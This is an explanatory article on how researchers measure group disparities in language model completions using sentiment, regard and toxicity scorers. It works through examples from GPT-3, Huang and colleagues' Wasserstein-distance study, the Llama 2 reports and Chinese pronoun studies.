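# Measuring Group Disparities in Language Model Output: Sentiment, Toxicity and Violent Completions

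## How group disparities in generated text are measured

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word from the words before it. Most of that text comes from the web, and the model picks up the associations in it, including those between social groups and good or bad things. A group disparity in generated text is a difference between what a model writes about one group and what it writes about another. Researchers have measured such differences since at least 2019, for groups defined by gender, race, religion, profession and other characteristics, which they call sensitive attributes. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (November 2026) still runs model output through three automatic classifiers, which measure sentiment (how positive or negative the language is), regard (how well or badly a text makes a group look) and toxicity (how rude, abusive or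 hateful a text is).

### Prompts, completions and sampling

A prompt is the text a person gives the model, and a completion is the text the model adds. Given the prompt "The nurse opened the", the model computes a probability for every word that could come next. The software then picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process. The same prompt therefore produces a different completion on almost every run. Because a single offensive completion is weak evidence about the model, researchers have to generate many completions and average the results.

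A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each word. At low temperatures it nearly always picks one of the most likely words, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Higher temperatures give more varied text, some of it incoherent. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that no temperature is the natural choice. This is a problem because the choice can change the size of a measured gap between groups, and even its direction.

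A base model has been trained only to continue text. A chat model is a base model trained further to answer users and avoid harmful output, often using human ratings of its answers. Most of the measures date from when base models were the norm, and some researchers deliberately tested only base models. *ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) tested five families of base models and excluded chat models on the ground that nobody fully knew whether training on human feedback removes biases or only hides them.

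### The four parts of a measure

Every measure of this kind has four parts: prompts that indicate different groups, completions sampled from the model, a scorer that gives each completion a number or label, and a summary of how the scores differ between groups.

The prompts usually come from templates, which are sentences with a blank for the group. For example, "The ___ worked as" becomes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Prompts like these, which differ only in the words marking the group, are called counterfactual prompts. Esiobu and colleagues expanded a set of 60 templates into 214,460 prompts by filling the blank with phrases like "Catholic grandmother". Other prompt sets are drawn from existing text. BOLD, one of the most common, consists of more than 23,000 sentence openings from Wikipedia, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". These read more naturally, but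 openings about Islam and Hinduism differ in more than the name of the religion.

The researcher has to fix how many completions to draw per prompt, their maximum length and the sampling temperature. The scorer can be quite crude. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) sort the scorers for generated text into counts of the words that appear near a group's name, comparisons with an existing list of harmful words or words rated for emotion, and classifiers, which are separate models trained to label text. All of them need only the text itself, so they also work on commercial models whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect.

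Many measures with different names summarize scores in similar ways. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language processing, found 26 measures that met their criteria, and showed that 22 of them combine a scoring function with a comparison function. The comparison can be between pairs of groups, between each group and a background such as the whole test set, or across all groups at once. For example, *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) takes the mean sentiment for each group and averages the absolute differences over all pairs.

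In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) draw on social science to divide evaluation into much the same parts. They describe any evaluation as measuring an amount of a concept in instances from a population. Here the scorer stands in for the concept, the completions are the instances, the prompts define the population, and the summary gives the amount. They argue that a measurement can go wrong in any of these four parts, whereas critics had mostly focused on the concept.

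### A worked example

For example, a researcher might draw 200 completions for each of two groups, A and B, and use a scorer that labels each completion hostile or not hostile. If it labels 12 hostile for group A and 30 for group B, the rates are 6% and 15%. The difference is 9 percentage points, and the ratio is 15 / 6 = 2.5.

Both numbers are correct, and with rates this high they give the same impression. If further training makes hostile text rare, a second test might flag 1 completion in 200 (0.5%) for group A and 3 in 200 (1.5%) for group B. The difference would then have shrunk from 9 percentage points to 1, but the ratio would have risen from 2.5 to 3. The same results could therefore be reported as a disparity that has nearly gone or one that has grown, depending on which measure is used.

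The difference shows how many more hostile completions one group would receive. Over 100,000 completions per group, group B would receive 9,000 more than group A before the further training and 1,000 more after it. The ratio shows how many times as often group B receives them, but at low rates a single completion can change it greatly. One more flagged completion for group A in the second test would reduce the ratio from 3 to 1.5, and one fewer would leave it undefined, since the divisor would be zero. The ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. In the first test the rates of acceptable text are 94% and 85%, still 9 points apart, but their ratio is only 1.1. Czarnowska and colleagues found that the difference was the usual choice where each group had a single score, and that only two of the measures they catalogued used a ratio. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended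 Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2022) reports ratios throughout. The safest practice is to report both groups' rates, so that readers can calculate either measure.

### The bias tests in the GPT-3 paper

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI base model that was then the largest language model. The paper also tested the model's output for disparities by gender, race and religion, and these tests became a starting point for later work.

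The best-known result concerns occupations. Brown and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The detective was a" and measured the probability that the next word would be male ("man", "male") or female ("woman", "female"). A male word was more probable for 83% of 388 occupations. Legislator, banker, professor emeritus, mason and sheriff leaned heavily male, while midwife, nurse, receptionist and housekeeper leaned female. They then averaged the logarithm of the ratio of female to male probability across occupations, with zero meaning balance. The average was −1.11 for the plain prompt, −2.14 when "competent" was added before the occupation, and −1.15 when "incompetent" was added. If the logarithms are natural, a male word was about three times as probable as a female one for a typical occupation with the plain prompt, and about eight and a half times as probable with "competent".

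This test differs from the four-part pattern because it takes probabilities directly from the model and looks for gender in the output instead of putting it in the prompt. The 83% is less informative than the comparison between versions, because whether a list of 388 occupations leans male or female depends partly on which jobs are on it and who holds them. All three versions use the same jobs, so the make-up of the list cannot explain why "competent" nearly doubled the average and "incompetent" hardly changed it.

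In a companion test, the model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about people such as an advisor and an advisee. The largest version of GPT-3 was the most accurate, at 64.17%. It was also the only version more accurate for female than for male pronouns (81.7% against 76.7%) when the right answer was the person named by occupation. Brown and colleagues took this as preliminary evidence that larger models are more robust to this sort of error.

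The other tests did use sampled completions, 800 for each prompt, each about 50 words or word-pieces long, at temperature 1. For gender, the researchers used prompts such as "He was very" and "She was very" and looked for descriptive words that appeared disproportionately with one pronoun. "Beautiful" appeared 158 times with female pronouns, compared with an average of about 24 for qualifying words. The female list also included "gorgeous", "petite" and "bubbly", while the male list included "large", "lazy" and "jolly". Every word except "beautiful" appeared fewer than 30 times, so the evidence is stronger for a general tendency to describe women by their appearance than for any one word's place on a list.

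To compare sentiment across races, Brown and colleagues gave seven models of different sizes prompts that named the race of a man, a woman or a person and stopped just before the description, such as "The {race} man was very". They scored the words that appeared disproportionately with each race using a dictionary that rates each word's sentiment from −100 to 100, with "amicable" at 87.5, "horrid" at −87.5 and "chalet" at 0. "Asian" had the highest sentiment in three of the seven models, and "Black" the lowest in five. The differences narrowed slightly in the larger models. They warn that the prompts push the model into writing about race, which it might seldom do otherwise, and that because the dictionary scores single words, an insult and a sober sentence about slavery both lower the score of the group they mention.

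For religion, prompts such as "Christians are" produced lists of the ten words most favoured for each of six religious categories. The list for Islam includes "terrorism" alongside "pillars", "fasting" and "prophet", and "violent" and "terrorist" are in the top 40. Buddhism has "wisdom" and "enlightenment", Christianity "grace" but also "ignorant" and "judgmental", and atheism "cool", "mad" and "arrogant". The lists have no counts, so they show that the model linked Islam with terrorism more than it did other religions, but not how often. A year later, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) reported in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* that 66 of 100 completions of one prompt about Muslims were violent by their list of keywords.

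Brown and colleagues called their analysis preliminary, and GPT-3 is long out of date, but newer models still show group differences. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports gender and racial differences in stories written by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. In that study, commercial models showed less bias than open ones, and bias rose as the tasks became more open-ended.

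### Harm from portrayal and harm from decisions

A gap in scores matters because of the harm it may indicate, and the literature distinguishes two kinds. Representational harm comes from how a text depicts a group, for example as violent or stupid, or from leaving the group out entirely. A chatbot that repeatedly depicts burglars as Muslim causes this kind of harm. Allocational harm comes from decisions that deprive members of a group of jobs, loans, housing or services, as when a screening tool ranks Muslim applicants lower.

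Gaps in sentiment, regard and toxicity are evidence only of how a model portrays groups, and that evidence is incomplete. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) separate what a system does in its text, such as stereotyping or demeaning, from the effect in the world, which is the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. Under their definition, a stereotype can be flattering. For example, a sentiment scorer would rate "beautiful" highly in GPT-3's completions of "She was very", so the women's completions could score higher on average than the men's despite the stereotype.

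The link between how text portrays a group and decisions about its members is less direct, and researchers have often assumed it without testing it. Blodgett and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, found that 16% of the papers they surveyed named an immediate harm from portrayal, such as stereotyping, alongside a more distant harm from decisions. When the first harm was stereotyping, the second was usually a hypothetical effect on résumé filtering. Rauh and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, observed that researchers rarely benchmark the real-world disparities that generated text leads to.

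Decisions also tend to involve choosing between people, and tests that require such a choice give different results. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same content in two forms, yes-or-no questions about one option at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?") and a forced choice between two options. On three of the five main gender tests, the separate questions gave gaps barely above 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Forced choices gave larger gaps almost everywhere. These were not always in the expected direction, since the models tended to favour women when handing out an advantage. A small gap between separately prompted groups is therefore weak evidence that a model will show little disparity when someone uses it to choose between candidates.

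### From a gap to a claim of bias

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluators should, like social scientists, separate disputes about what a concept ought to mean from disputes about whether an instrument measures it. The inference from "group B's completions scored worse" to "the model is biased against group B" involves both kinds of dispute and requires five premises.

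1. The prompts differ only in the group. If the wording around the group's name differs too, as it does in BOLD's Wikipedia sentences, the gap may belong to the wording.

2. The scorer works equally well on text about every group. Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that toxicity classifiers flag African-American English too often, and that sentiment classifiers can mark statements about disabled people as negative when they are not. Such a scorer can find a gap in texts that treat the groups identically.

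3. The gap is larger than chance would produce. A second run of the worked example would not give exactly 12 and 30 again.

4. The groups ought to score the same. This is the one premise about values, and its usual form is demographic parity. For a scorer that only flags or passes, parity requires the same flagged rate for every group. For graded scores, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, require the same distribution of scores: for any threshold t, the probability of a score above t must be equal for both groups. That way the verdict does not hang on one arbitrary cut-off. Parity is indifferent to the level, so a model that produced hostile text 40% of the time for everybody would satisfy it. It can also condemn accurate text, since an honest paragraph about the history of a persecuted group will contain more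 grim words than one about a group that was left in peace.

5. The gap bears on harm in real use. Test prompts are a sample of something, and seldom of what users type. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of prompts written by testers who are trying to provoke bad output: anyone who used them to estimate how often ordinary users meet stereotypes would probably arrive at a figure far too high.

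## Sentiment gaps across professions, names and countries

Sentiment was one of the first properties researchers compared in completions about different groups, partly because people had already built sentiment-scoring tools to sort tweets and product reviews. The three common kinds are a word list with rules, a trained classifier, and a ratio of positive to negative words.

### How a text gets a sentiment score

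VADER is the best-known sentiment tool that combines a word list with rules. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 to 4, and kept about 7,500. "Okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Five rules then adjust these values. Exclamation marks and capital letters strengthen a word, and modifiers such as "extremely" or "marginally" strengthen or weaken it. A negation shortly before a word reverses its sentiment, and the text after "but" counts for more than the text before it.

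The adjusted values add up to a total, x. The formula that Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, use to turn this total into a score between −1 and 1 is:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

"The book was good" contains one listed word, so x is 1.9 and the score is 1.9 / √18.61 = 0.44. In "At least it isn't a horrible book", the negation multiplies −2.5 by −0.74, which gives 1.85 and a score of 0.43. The scores are nearly equal, even though the second sentence is much fainter praise. Both match the sample output in vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*. Five words worth 1.9 each would bring the score to 0.93, so a longer completion can score further from zero just because it has more listed words.

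On tweets, VADER's scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of 20 human raters, about as well as a single rater's scores did. Hutto and Gilbert designed VADER for tweets, but completions about countries or professions often read more like news. Researchers who want labels must also choose cut-offs. Hutto and Gilbert set theirs at −0.05 and 0.05, whereas vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* lists −0.5 and 0.5 as typical, and *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) uses −0.5 and 0.5. "The book was good" is positive with a cut-off of 0.05 and neutral with a cut-off of 0.5.

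A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have labelled, and it can use anything in a sentence that helps predict the label, including word order and context. This usually makes it more accurate than a fixed word list, but it also means the classifier can learn to treat a name or a nationality as a sign of negative text.

The opinion-word ratio is the crudest of the three. It counts the positive words (p) and negative words (n) in a text and computes p/(p+n), or 0.5 if the text has neither. Two positive words and one negative word give 0.67. A text with no negative words scores 1 whether it has one positive word or ten. The measure's advantage is that its word lists contain no group names, so naming a group doesn't directly affect the score.

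Different scorers can rate the same text quite differently. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) reports results from three scorers on the same 112,000 sentences. The word list VADER labelled 49% positive, another word list, LIWC, labelled 44%, and a classifier labelled 40%. A model's average under one scorer therefore can't be compared with another model's average under a different scorer.

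All three also fail to distinguish the overall sentiment of a sentence from how it portrays a particular person. "The landlord was horrible to the nurse" and "The nurse was horrible to the landlord" contain the same words and get the same VADER score, although only the second makes the nurse look bad. Sheng and colleagues developed the regard metric in 2019 to capture that difference.

### Bias in the scorers

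A gap in scores can come from the scorer instead of the language model. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested for this with 8,640 short sentences that they made from 11 templates, in pairs such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". For race, they compared first names common among African Americans, such as Latisha and Darnell, with names common among European Americans, such as Heather and Adam. They collected scores from 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition. Each system rated text from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or overall positivity.

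Both sentences in a pair express the same feeling, so an unbiased system should score them alike, but most systems did not. Of the 36 systems that rated positivity, 22 consistently gave higher scores to the sentences about women, 9 gave higher scores to those about men, and 5 showed no significant difference. On race, 29 of the 36 rated sentences with European American names as more positive, and 4 did the reverse. Of the 46 systems that rated anger, 28 gave higher anger scores to sentences with African American names. Accuracy did not prevent bias, since most of the systems without a significant gender difference had done poorly in the competition.

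The differences were mostly small. Among systems with a significant bias, the average gap was at most 0.03, although the largest gap for a single pair was 0.34. On sentences with no emotion word, such as "I saw ___ in the market", 31 of the 36 positivity systems showed no significant gender difference. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the subset allowed only 44 comparisons per system instead of 1,584, and its average gaps tended to be slightly larger.

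These systems date from 2018, and the sentences were much shorter than a typical completion. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that a longer text may contain several gendered words, whose effects could add up. Their figures still give a rough idea of how large scorer bias can be. A bias of 0.03 couldn't account for a gap of 0.13 between two groups' completions, but it could account for all of a gap of 0.02. Researchers can check their own scorer the same way, by scoring sentences that differ only in the group's name.

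### Comparing 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 names

Huang and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, knew of this problem and used three scorers: a commercial service from Google, a classifier that got 92.7% of a standard set of test sentences right, and the opinion-word ratio, which got 69.6%. They scored text from two language models of their own, one trained on news articles and the other on Wikipedia, and from GPT-2, an OpenAI base model from 2019.

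They wrote ten templates for each of three sensitive attributes and sampled 1,000 completions per prompt, each up to 50 words or word-pieces long, at temperature 1.

| Attribute | Values | Example template | Completions per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 10 countries | "People from ___ are" | 100,000 |
| Occupation | 29 occupations | "Working as a/an ___ is" | 290,000 |
| Name | 17 female and 17 male names | "My coworker, ___, is a" | 340,000 |

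The countries were Syria, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, Iraq, Denmark, Iceland, Finland, Chile and Italy. Huang and colleagues chose them from a longer list because their completions tended to be the most positive or the most negative. The average gap among these ten is therefore larger than one would expect between countries picked at random.

### The Wasserstein-1 distance

To compare groups A and B, Huang and colleagues measure how far their scores depart from demographic parity. Let S be the score of a completion, between 0 and 1. At a threshold t, the departure is the difference between the two groups' shares of completions above t, or |P_A(S > t) − P_B(S > t)|. Averaging this difference over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each, gives the Wasserstein-1 distance:

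W₁(A, B) = ∫₀¹ |P_A(S > t) − P_B(S > t)| dt

W₁ is also the smallest average shift that would make group A's scores match group B's. Moving a score from 0.2 to 0.5 carries it across every threshold in between, a stretch of 0.3, so the average shift equals the share of scores that cross each threshold, added up over all thresholds. At any threshold t, the share that crosses must be at least the difference between the two groups' shares above t. Matching the lowest score with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest and so on achieves this minimum at every threshold. For two samples of equal size, W₁ is therefore the average absolute difference between scores paired in sorted order.

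Take three completions for group A with scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three for group B with scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Threshold between | Share of A above | Share of B above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is 1/3 over a total length of 0.6 and zero elsewhere, so the distance is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. Pairing the sorted scores gives the same distance, since each of B's scores is 0.2 above its partner. The means, 0.4 and 0.6, also differ by 0.2.

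Suppose that two completions for one group both score a neutral 0.5, while two for another group score 0.1 (very negative) and 0.9 (very positive). Both means are 0.5, so comparing the averages would show no difference. But at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.5, all of the first group's completions score above it and only half of the second group's do. Between 0.5 and 0.9, none of the first group's completions score above the threshold and half of the second group's still do. The two fractions differ by 1/2 across a range of 0.8, so the distance is 0.4.

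The distance is never smaller than the difference in means. Unlike that difference, it has no sign, so the distance alone doesn't show which group had worse scores. It also depends on the scale, and scoring the same texts from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 doubles it. Because any two finite samples differ a little by chance, it is almost never exactly zero.

Huang and colleagues summarize the distances in two ways. The first, which they call individual fairness, compares groups within each template:

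I.F. = 2 / (M × K × (K − 1)) × the sum of W₁ over all templates and all pairs of groups

Here M is the number of templates and K is the number of groups. Ten countries make 45 pairs, so with ten templates the result is the average of 450 distances. The name comes from the principle that similar individuals should be treated similarly, although here it is applied to similar prompts rather than people.

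The second, group fairness, pools all the templates. It compares each group's scores (P_a) with the scores for the whole set of completions (P*):

G.F. = (1 / K) × the sum of W₁(P_a, P*) over all groups

A lower value means a smaller gap on both measures, but the two aren't interchangeable. If bakers score higher on one template and accountants score higher on another by the same amount, pooling the templates can hide both gaps. G.F. also compares each group with a whole set that includes that group, so for two groups of equal size, such as the female and male names, it is exactly half the distance between them.

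### Bakers, accountants and designers

In the best-known example, Huang and colleagues had GPT-2 complete the template "My friend is a/an ___, and we" 1,000 times with "baker" and 1,000 times with "accountant", then scored the sentiment of the completions with Google's service. The baker completions were more positive. The distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13, meaning that the shares of completions above a threshold differed by 13 percentage points, averaged over all thresholds. GPT-2 had larger gaps than the models trained on news and Wikipedia in most comparisons, possibly because its training text came from the web.

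Huang and colleagues then tried to reduce the gaps in their own two models. They continued training with a penalty that applied whenever swapping one group's name for another changed the model's internal state. One version penalized any change in that state, while the other penalized only changes that affected the output of a sentiment classifier applied to it. Both versions reduced the gaps under all three scorers, and a stronger penalty usually reduced them further.

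Two people also labelled some of the completions as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1), which avoids the problem of biased software. For "You are a designer, and you" and "You are an accountant, and you", the distance fell from 0.333 before the extra training to 0.056 after it. For "Libya is" and "Iceland is", it fell from 0.291 to 0.155. The samples were small, at 50 sentences per prompt, and the two labellers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but the drop for designers and accountants is still large. The 0.333 isn't comparable with GPT-2's 0.13 because the models, prompts and scorers were all different.

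In a separate check on 100 random sentences, all three scorers ranked the sentences in roughly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.79 for the classifier, 0.75 for Google's service and 0.67 for the opinion-word ratio. This supports the scorers' accuracy in general, but it doesn't show that they were equally accurate for each group. Huang and colleagues also left out any sentence that a labeller had marked as partly positive and partly negative.

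Increasing the penalty narrowed the gaps but also made the completions less relevant to the prompt. The figures below are for the news model on the occupation prompts, with the penalty based on the sentiment classifier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better.

| Strength of penalty | Completions related to the prompt | Completions that mention the occupation | Perplexity |
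|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 9.9% | 17.9 |
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.4% | 17.6 |
| 100 | 10.8% | 4.5% | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 8.4% | 2.4% | 17.9 |

Perplexity, a standard measure of quality, hardly moved, so it would not have revealed the change. The human-scored result for designers and accountants came from the model with a penalty of 100, which mentioned the occupation less than half as often as the original did. Some of its improvement may come from text that was no longer about designers or accountants. The Libya and Iceland result looks less impressive, but the share of completions that mentioned the country fell only from 23.0% to 19.6%. A model whose output did not depend on the group at all would get a perfect score on both fairness measures. In the most extreme case, one model wrote almost the same irrelevant passage for a sheriff and for a designer.

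### When a negative completion is true

It isn't obvious that completions of "Libya is" and "Iceland is" should get equal sentiment scores. Huang and colleagues trained one of their models on news articles, and much of the recent news about Libya has concerned a civil war. A completion that insults Libyans is the kind of harm the test is meant to find, but a possibly accurate report of the fighting would also get a low score. Syria and Iraq, two of the other countries chosen for their extreme scores, have also been at war.

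DeepMind saw this in Gopher, a much larger base model. Its 2021 report, *Scaling Language Models*, notes that Gopher often used words like "flee" and "escape" when describing Syria. The report warns that forcing equal sentiment across countries might erase historical and political context.

But war is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?* (2024) used VADER and other scorers to estimate, from chat models' output, how one nationality feels about another, and compared the estimates with opinion surveys. The correlations were usually above 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation, but it suggests that models also absorb people's attitudes towards other nationalities, which can be prejudiced.

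Comparing the templates could help separate the two explanations. A civil war is a natural subject after "Libya is" but much less so after "A musician from Libya is coming next week, and". If the second prompt produced as large a gap as the first, the news would be a poor explanation for it. The individual fairness measure averages over all ten templates, which hides differences between them. Reporting the gap for each template and reading some of the lowest-scoring completions would be more useful.

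Occupations raise a milder version of the same issue. Among the completions that Huang and colleagues print, one about an accountant mentions "hefty fees", another about an accountant mentions a discussion about taxation, and one about a baker describes friends getting together to bake cookies. Mentions of fees and taxes may lower a sentiment score without making accountants look bad.

### Sentiment in the Gopher and Llama reports

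Sentiment tests soon became routine in the reports that companies publish with new models. For Gopher, DeepMind reused the method of Huang and colleagues for occupations, countries, races and religions. It also added prompts that mention no group, such as "The person could", because writers often don't mention a person's group when it is the majority. Some groups had clearly lower average sentiment scores than others. The scores showed no clear trend with model size, which is evidence against the idea that scaling alone would fix the problem.

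In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta instead used VADER to score completions of the Wikipedia openings in BOLD, and interpreted a positive score as positive sentiment towards the group in the prompt. VADER doesn't measure sentiment towards a group, as the landlord and nurse examples show. Meta also scored the prompt and completion together, so each score partly reflects Wikipedia's text. Most of the scores for fascism were negative, and few people would want to correct that.

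The Llama 2 chat models scored higher than the base models overall, and the increase was largest for Islam and Sikhism. Higher scores for every group don't necessarily mean smaller gaps between groups. *Code Llama* (2023), also from Meta, gives average sentiment on BOLD prompts for five religious groups. The spread in the table is the highest group's score minus the lowest.

| Llama 2 size (parameters) | Base model: lowest to highest | Spread | Chat model: lowest to highest | Spread |
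|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.160 to 0.341 | 0.181 | 0.449 to 0.619 | 0.170 |
| 13 billion | 0.185 to 0.349 | 0.164 | 0.404 to 0.715 | 0.311 |
| 34 billion | 0.237 to 0.338 | 0.101 | 0.439 to 0.633 | 0.194 |

At every model size, the lowest-scoring group in the chat model scored higher than the highest-scoring group in the base model. Yet the gap between the highest and lowest groups barely changed at the smallest size and nearly doubled at the other two. This comparison is rough because one unusual group can widen the gap, but it gives no sign that chat training brought the groups closer together.

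*HALF* (2025) tested newer chat models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3, on BOLD. Liberalism and democracy again scored high on sentiment, and fascism and communism scored low or negative.

### "We" and "they" in Chinese models

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, compared pronouns rather than groups. They collected 297,600 completions from ten Chinese models, five base and five chat. Some prompts began "We are" or "They are", and others named one of 240 social groups, as in "As X, we are" and "As X, they are". Each pair of group prompts names the same group, so the gap in sentiment shows whether completions are warmer in a group's own voice than about it from outside. It doesn't show whether they are warmer for one group than for another.

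Three automatic scorers labelled each completion positive, neutral or negative, and the majority label was used. This label matched the human label on 83.5% of 200 sentences that three of the researchers labelled by hand. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the scorers and broke three-way ties, and it was also one of the ten models being tested.

With nearly every model, "we" completions were more likely to be positive and "they" completions more likely to be negative. Liu and colleagues report this as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference, and many of their ratios were small, between 1.0 and 1.2. If 20% of "they" completions were positive, an odds ratio of 1.2 would mean that about 23% of "we" completions were. Base models leaned more towards negative text about "them" than towards positive text about "us", and the gaps were often smaller in chat models. In the one base model that Liu and colleagues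 examined group by group, the ratios typically exceeded 1.4 for gender, race and nationality, but were close to or below 1 for ethnicity and education.

Written Chinese has two words for "they", a default form and one used only for women. In several models, the feminine form led to higher toxicity scores than the default form. Toxicity was also generally higher for "they" than for "we", typically by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap tended to persist in chat models even where the sentiment gap had narrowed.

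Filtering complicates these comparisons. Liu and colleagues discarded very short and repetitive completions, which left only 15% to 23% of the output from one chat model, Qwen3-8B. They argue that a single model is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, since it also appeared in the other chat models, where far more text passed the filter. But the filter sometimes kept different shares of the completions for the two pronouns. For the base model GLM-4-9B, it kept 58% of the "we" completions and 72% of the default "they" completions. If the discarded sentences differed in tone from the rest, filtering alone could create or hide a small gap.

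Liu and colleagues also analysed 4,079 sentences from real Chinese-language conversations with ChatGPT to see whether the pattern appears outside such tests. The chatbot's sentences showed the same preference for "we" over "they", while users' sentences showed no significant preference. This supports the general pattern, although ChatGPT is not one of the ten models. It does not support the finding about gender, because only 65 of the sentences used the feminine "they".

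Some of the printed completions raise the same difficulty as the reports of war. One model wrote that "they", in the feminine form, are often labelled "bad women". The sentence could be repeating a prejudice or describing one, and a sentiment label of "negative" would fit either reading.

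## Regard: how a text makes a group look

Regard measures how a text affects what people think of the person or group it describes. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) distinguish it from sentiment using example sentences in which XYZ stands for any group. In "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", the sentiment is positive because of the happy friend, but the regard for XYZ is negative. In "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone", the sentiment is negative, but the regard for XYZ is positive.

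Regard changes when a text gives information about XYZ's character or standing. If a neighbour murders XYZ, regard stays the same, because the murder happened to XYZ. Under the guidelines that Sheng and colleagues gave their labellers, a doctor gets positive regard, a waitress neutral and an escort negative. The labellers had to judge how most people would regard XYZ, whatever they thought themselves. Regard therefore reflects society's esteem for a role or trait, even where that esteem rests on prejudice. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) warns that human ratings of regard may themselves be biased.

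### Where sentiment and regard come apart

Sheng and colleagues wrote ten templates, five about respect, such as "XYZ was known for", and five about occupation, such as "XYZ worked as". In each template, they replaced XYZ with each of six groups: the woman and the man, the Black person and the White person, and the gay person and the straight person. For each of the 60 resulting prompts, they picked three completions that VADER, the word-list tool, scored as positive and three that it scored as negative.

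This gave 360 texts of at most one sentence each. Three people labelled every text for sentiment and regard, with the group's name replaced by XYZ so that it couldn't sway them. Sheng and colleagues kept the 302 texts whose majority label was positive, neutral or negative. On these three labels, the labellers agreed slightly more about regard (a kappa of 0.67) than about sentiment (0.60).

The table shows how closely the measures agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures ranked the texts identically.

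| Measures compared | Respect | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment and human regard | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER and human sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| VADER and human regard | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Respect prompts tend to produce adjectives like "bright" and "helpful", which sound positive and also praise the person. Job descriptions usually have neutral wording, but the jobs themselves carry prestige or stigma. For example, two sentiment tools scored "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. VADER matched human sentiment ratings almost as well for occupations as for respect, so its weaker match with regard ratings for occupations comes mostly from the difference between sentiment and regard.

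VADER's correlations would probably be lower on ordinary completions, because Sheng and colleagues left out the texts that VADER scored as neutral. Many job descriptions would likely get a neutral score.

### Which groups fared worse

Sheng and colleagues then trained a classifier on the human labels and used it to score 500 GPT-2 completions for each group in each context. Completions about Black people and gay people had more negative regard than those about White people and straight people in both contexts. Regard was more negative for men than for women in the respect context, but the reverse was true in the occupation context, where "prostitute" came up often in completions about women. Pooling the two contexts could therefore hide both gender gaps.

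For respect prompts, sentiment scores mostly showed gaps in the same direction as regard scores, but the gaps in the share of negative texts were smaller. For occupation prompts, regard showed larger gaps than sentiment in the share of negative texts and smaller gaps in the share of positive ones. Sheng and colleagues concluded that relying on sentiment may understate bias.

Regard can also understate bias. If a model described every woman as a waitress and every man as a bus driver, both jobs would probably get neutral regard scores, so the measured gap would be zero despite the stereotype.

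At least one of these results also held for later base models. Esiobu and colleagues used the same prompts on 16 models, testing one of them with two sampling settings. "The gay person" had the highest rate of negative regard in all 17 cases. For OPT-175B, a large model from Meta, the rate was about 50%.

### How accurate the regard classifier is

The original classifier is a version of BERT, a Google language model that researchers often adapt for labelling text. Sheng and colleagues trained it on 212 of the 302 texts, tuned it on 60 and tested it on the remaining 30. It labelled about 79% of the test texts correctly, well ahead of the alternatives they tried. But with only 30 test texts, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

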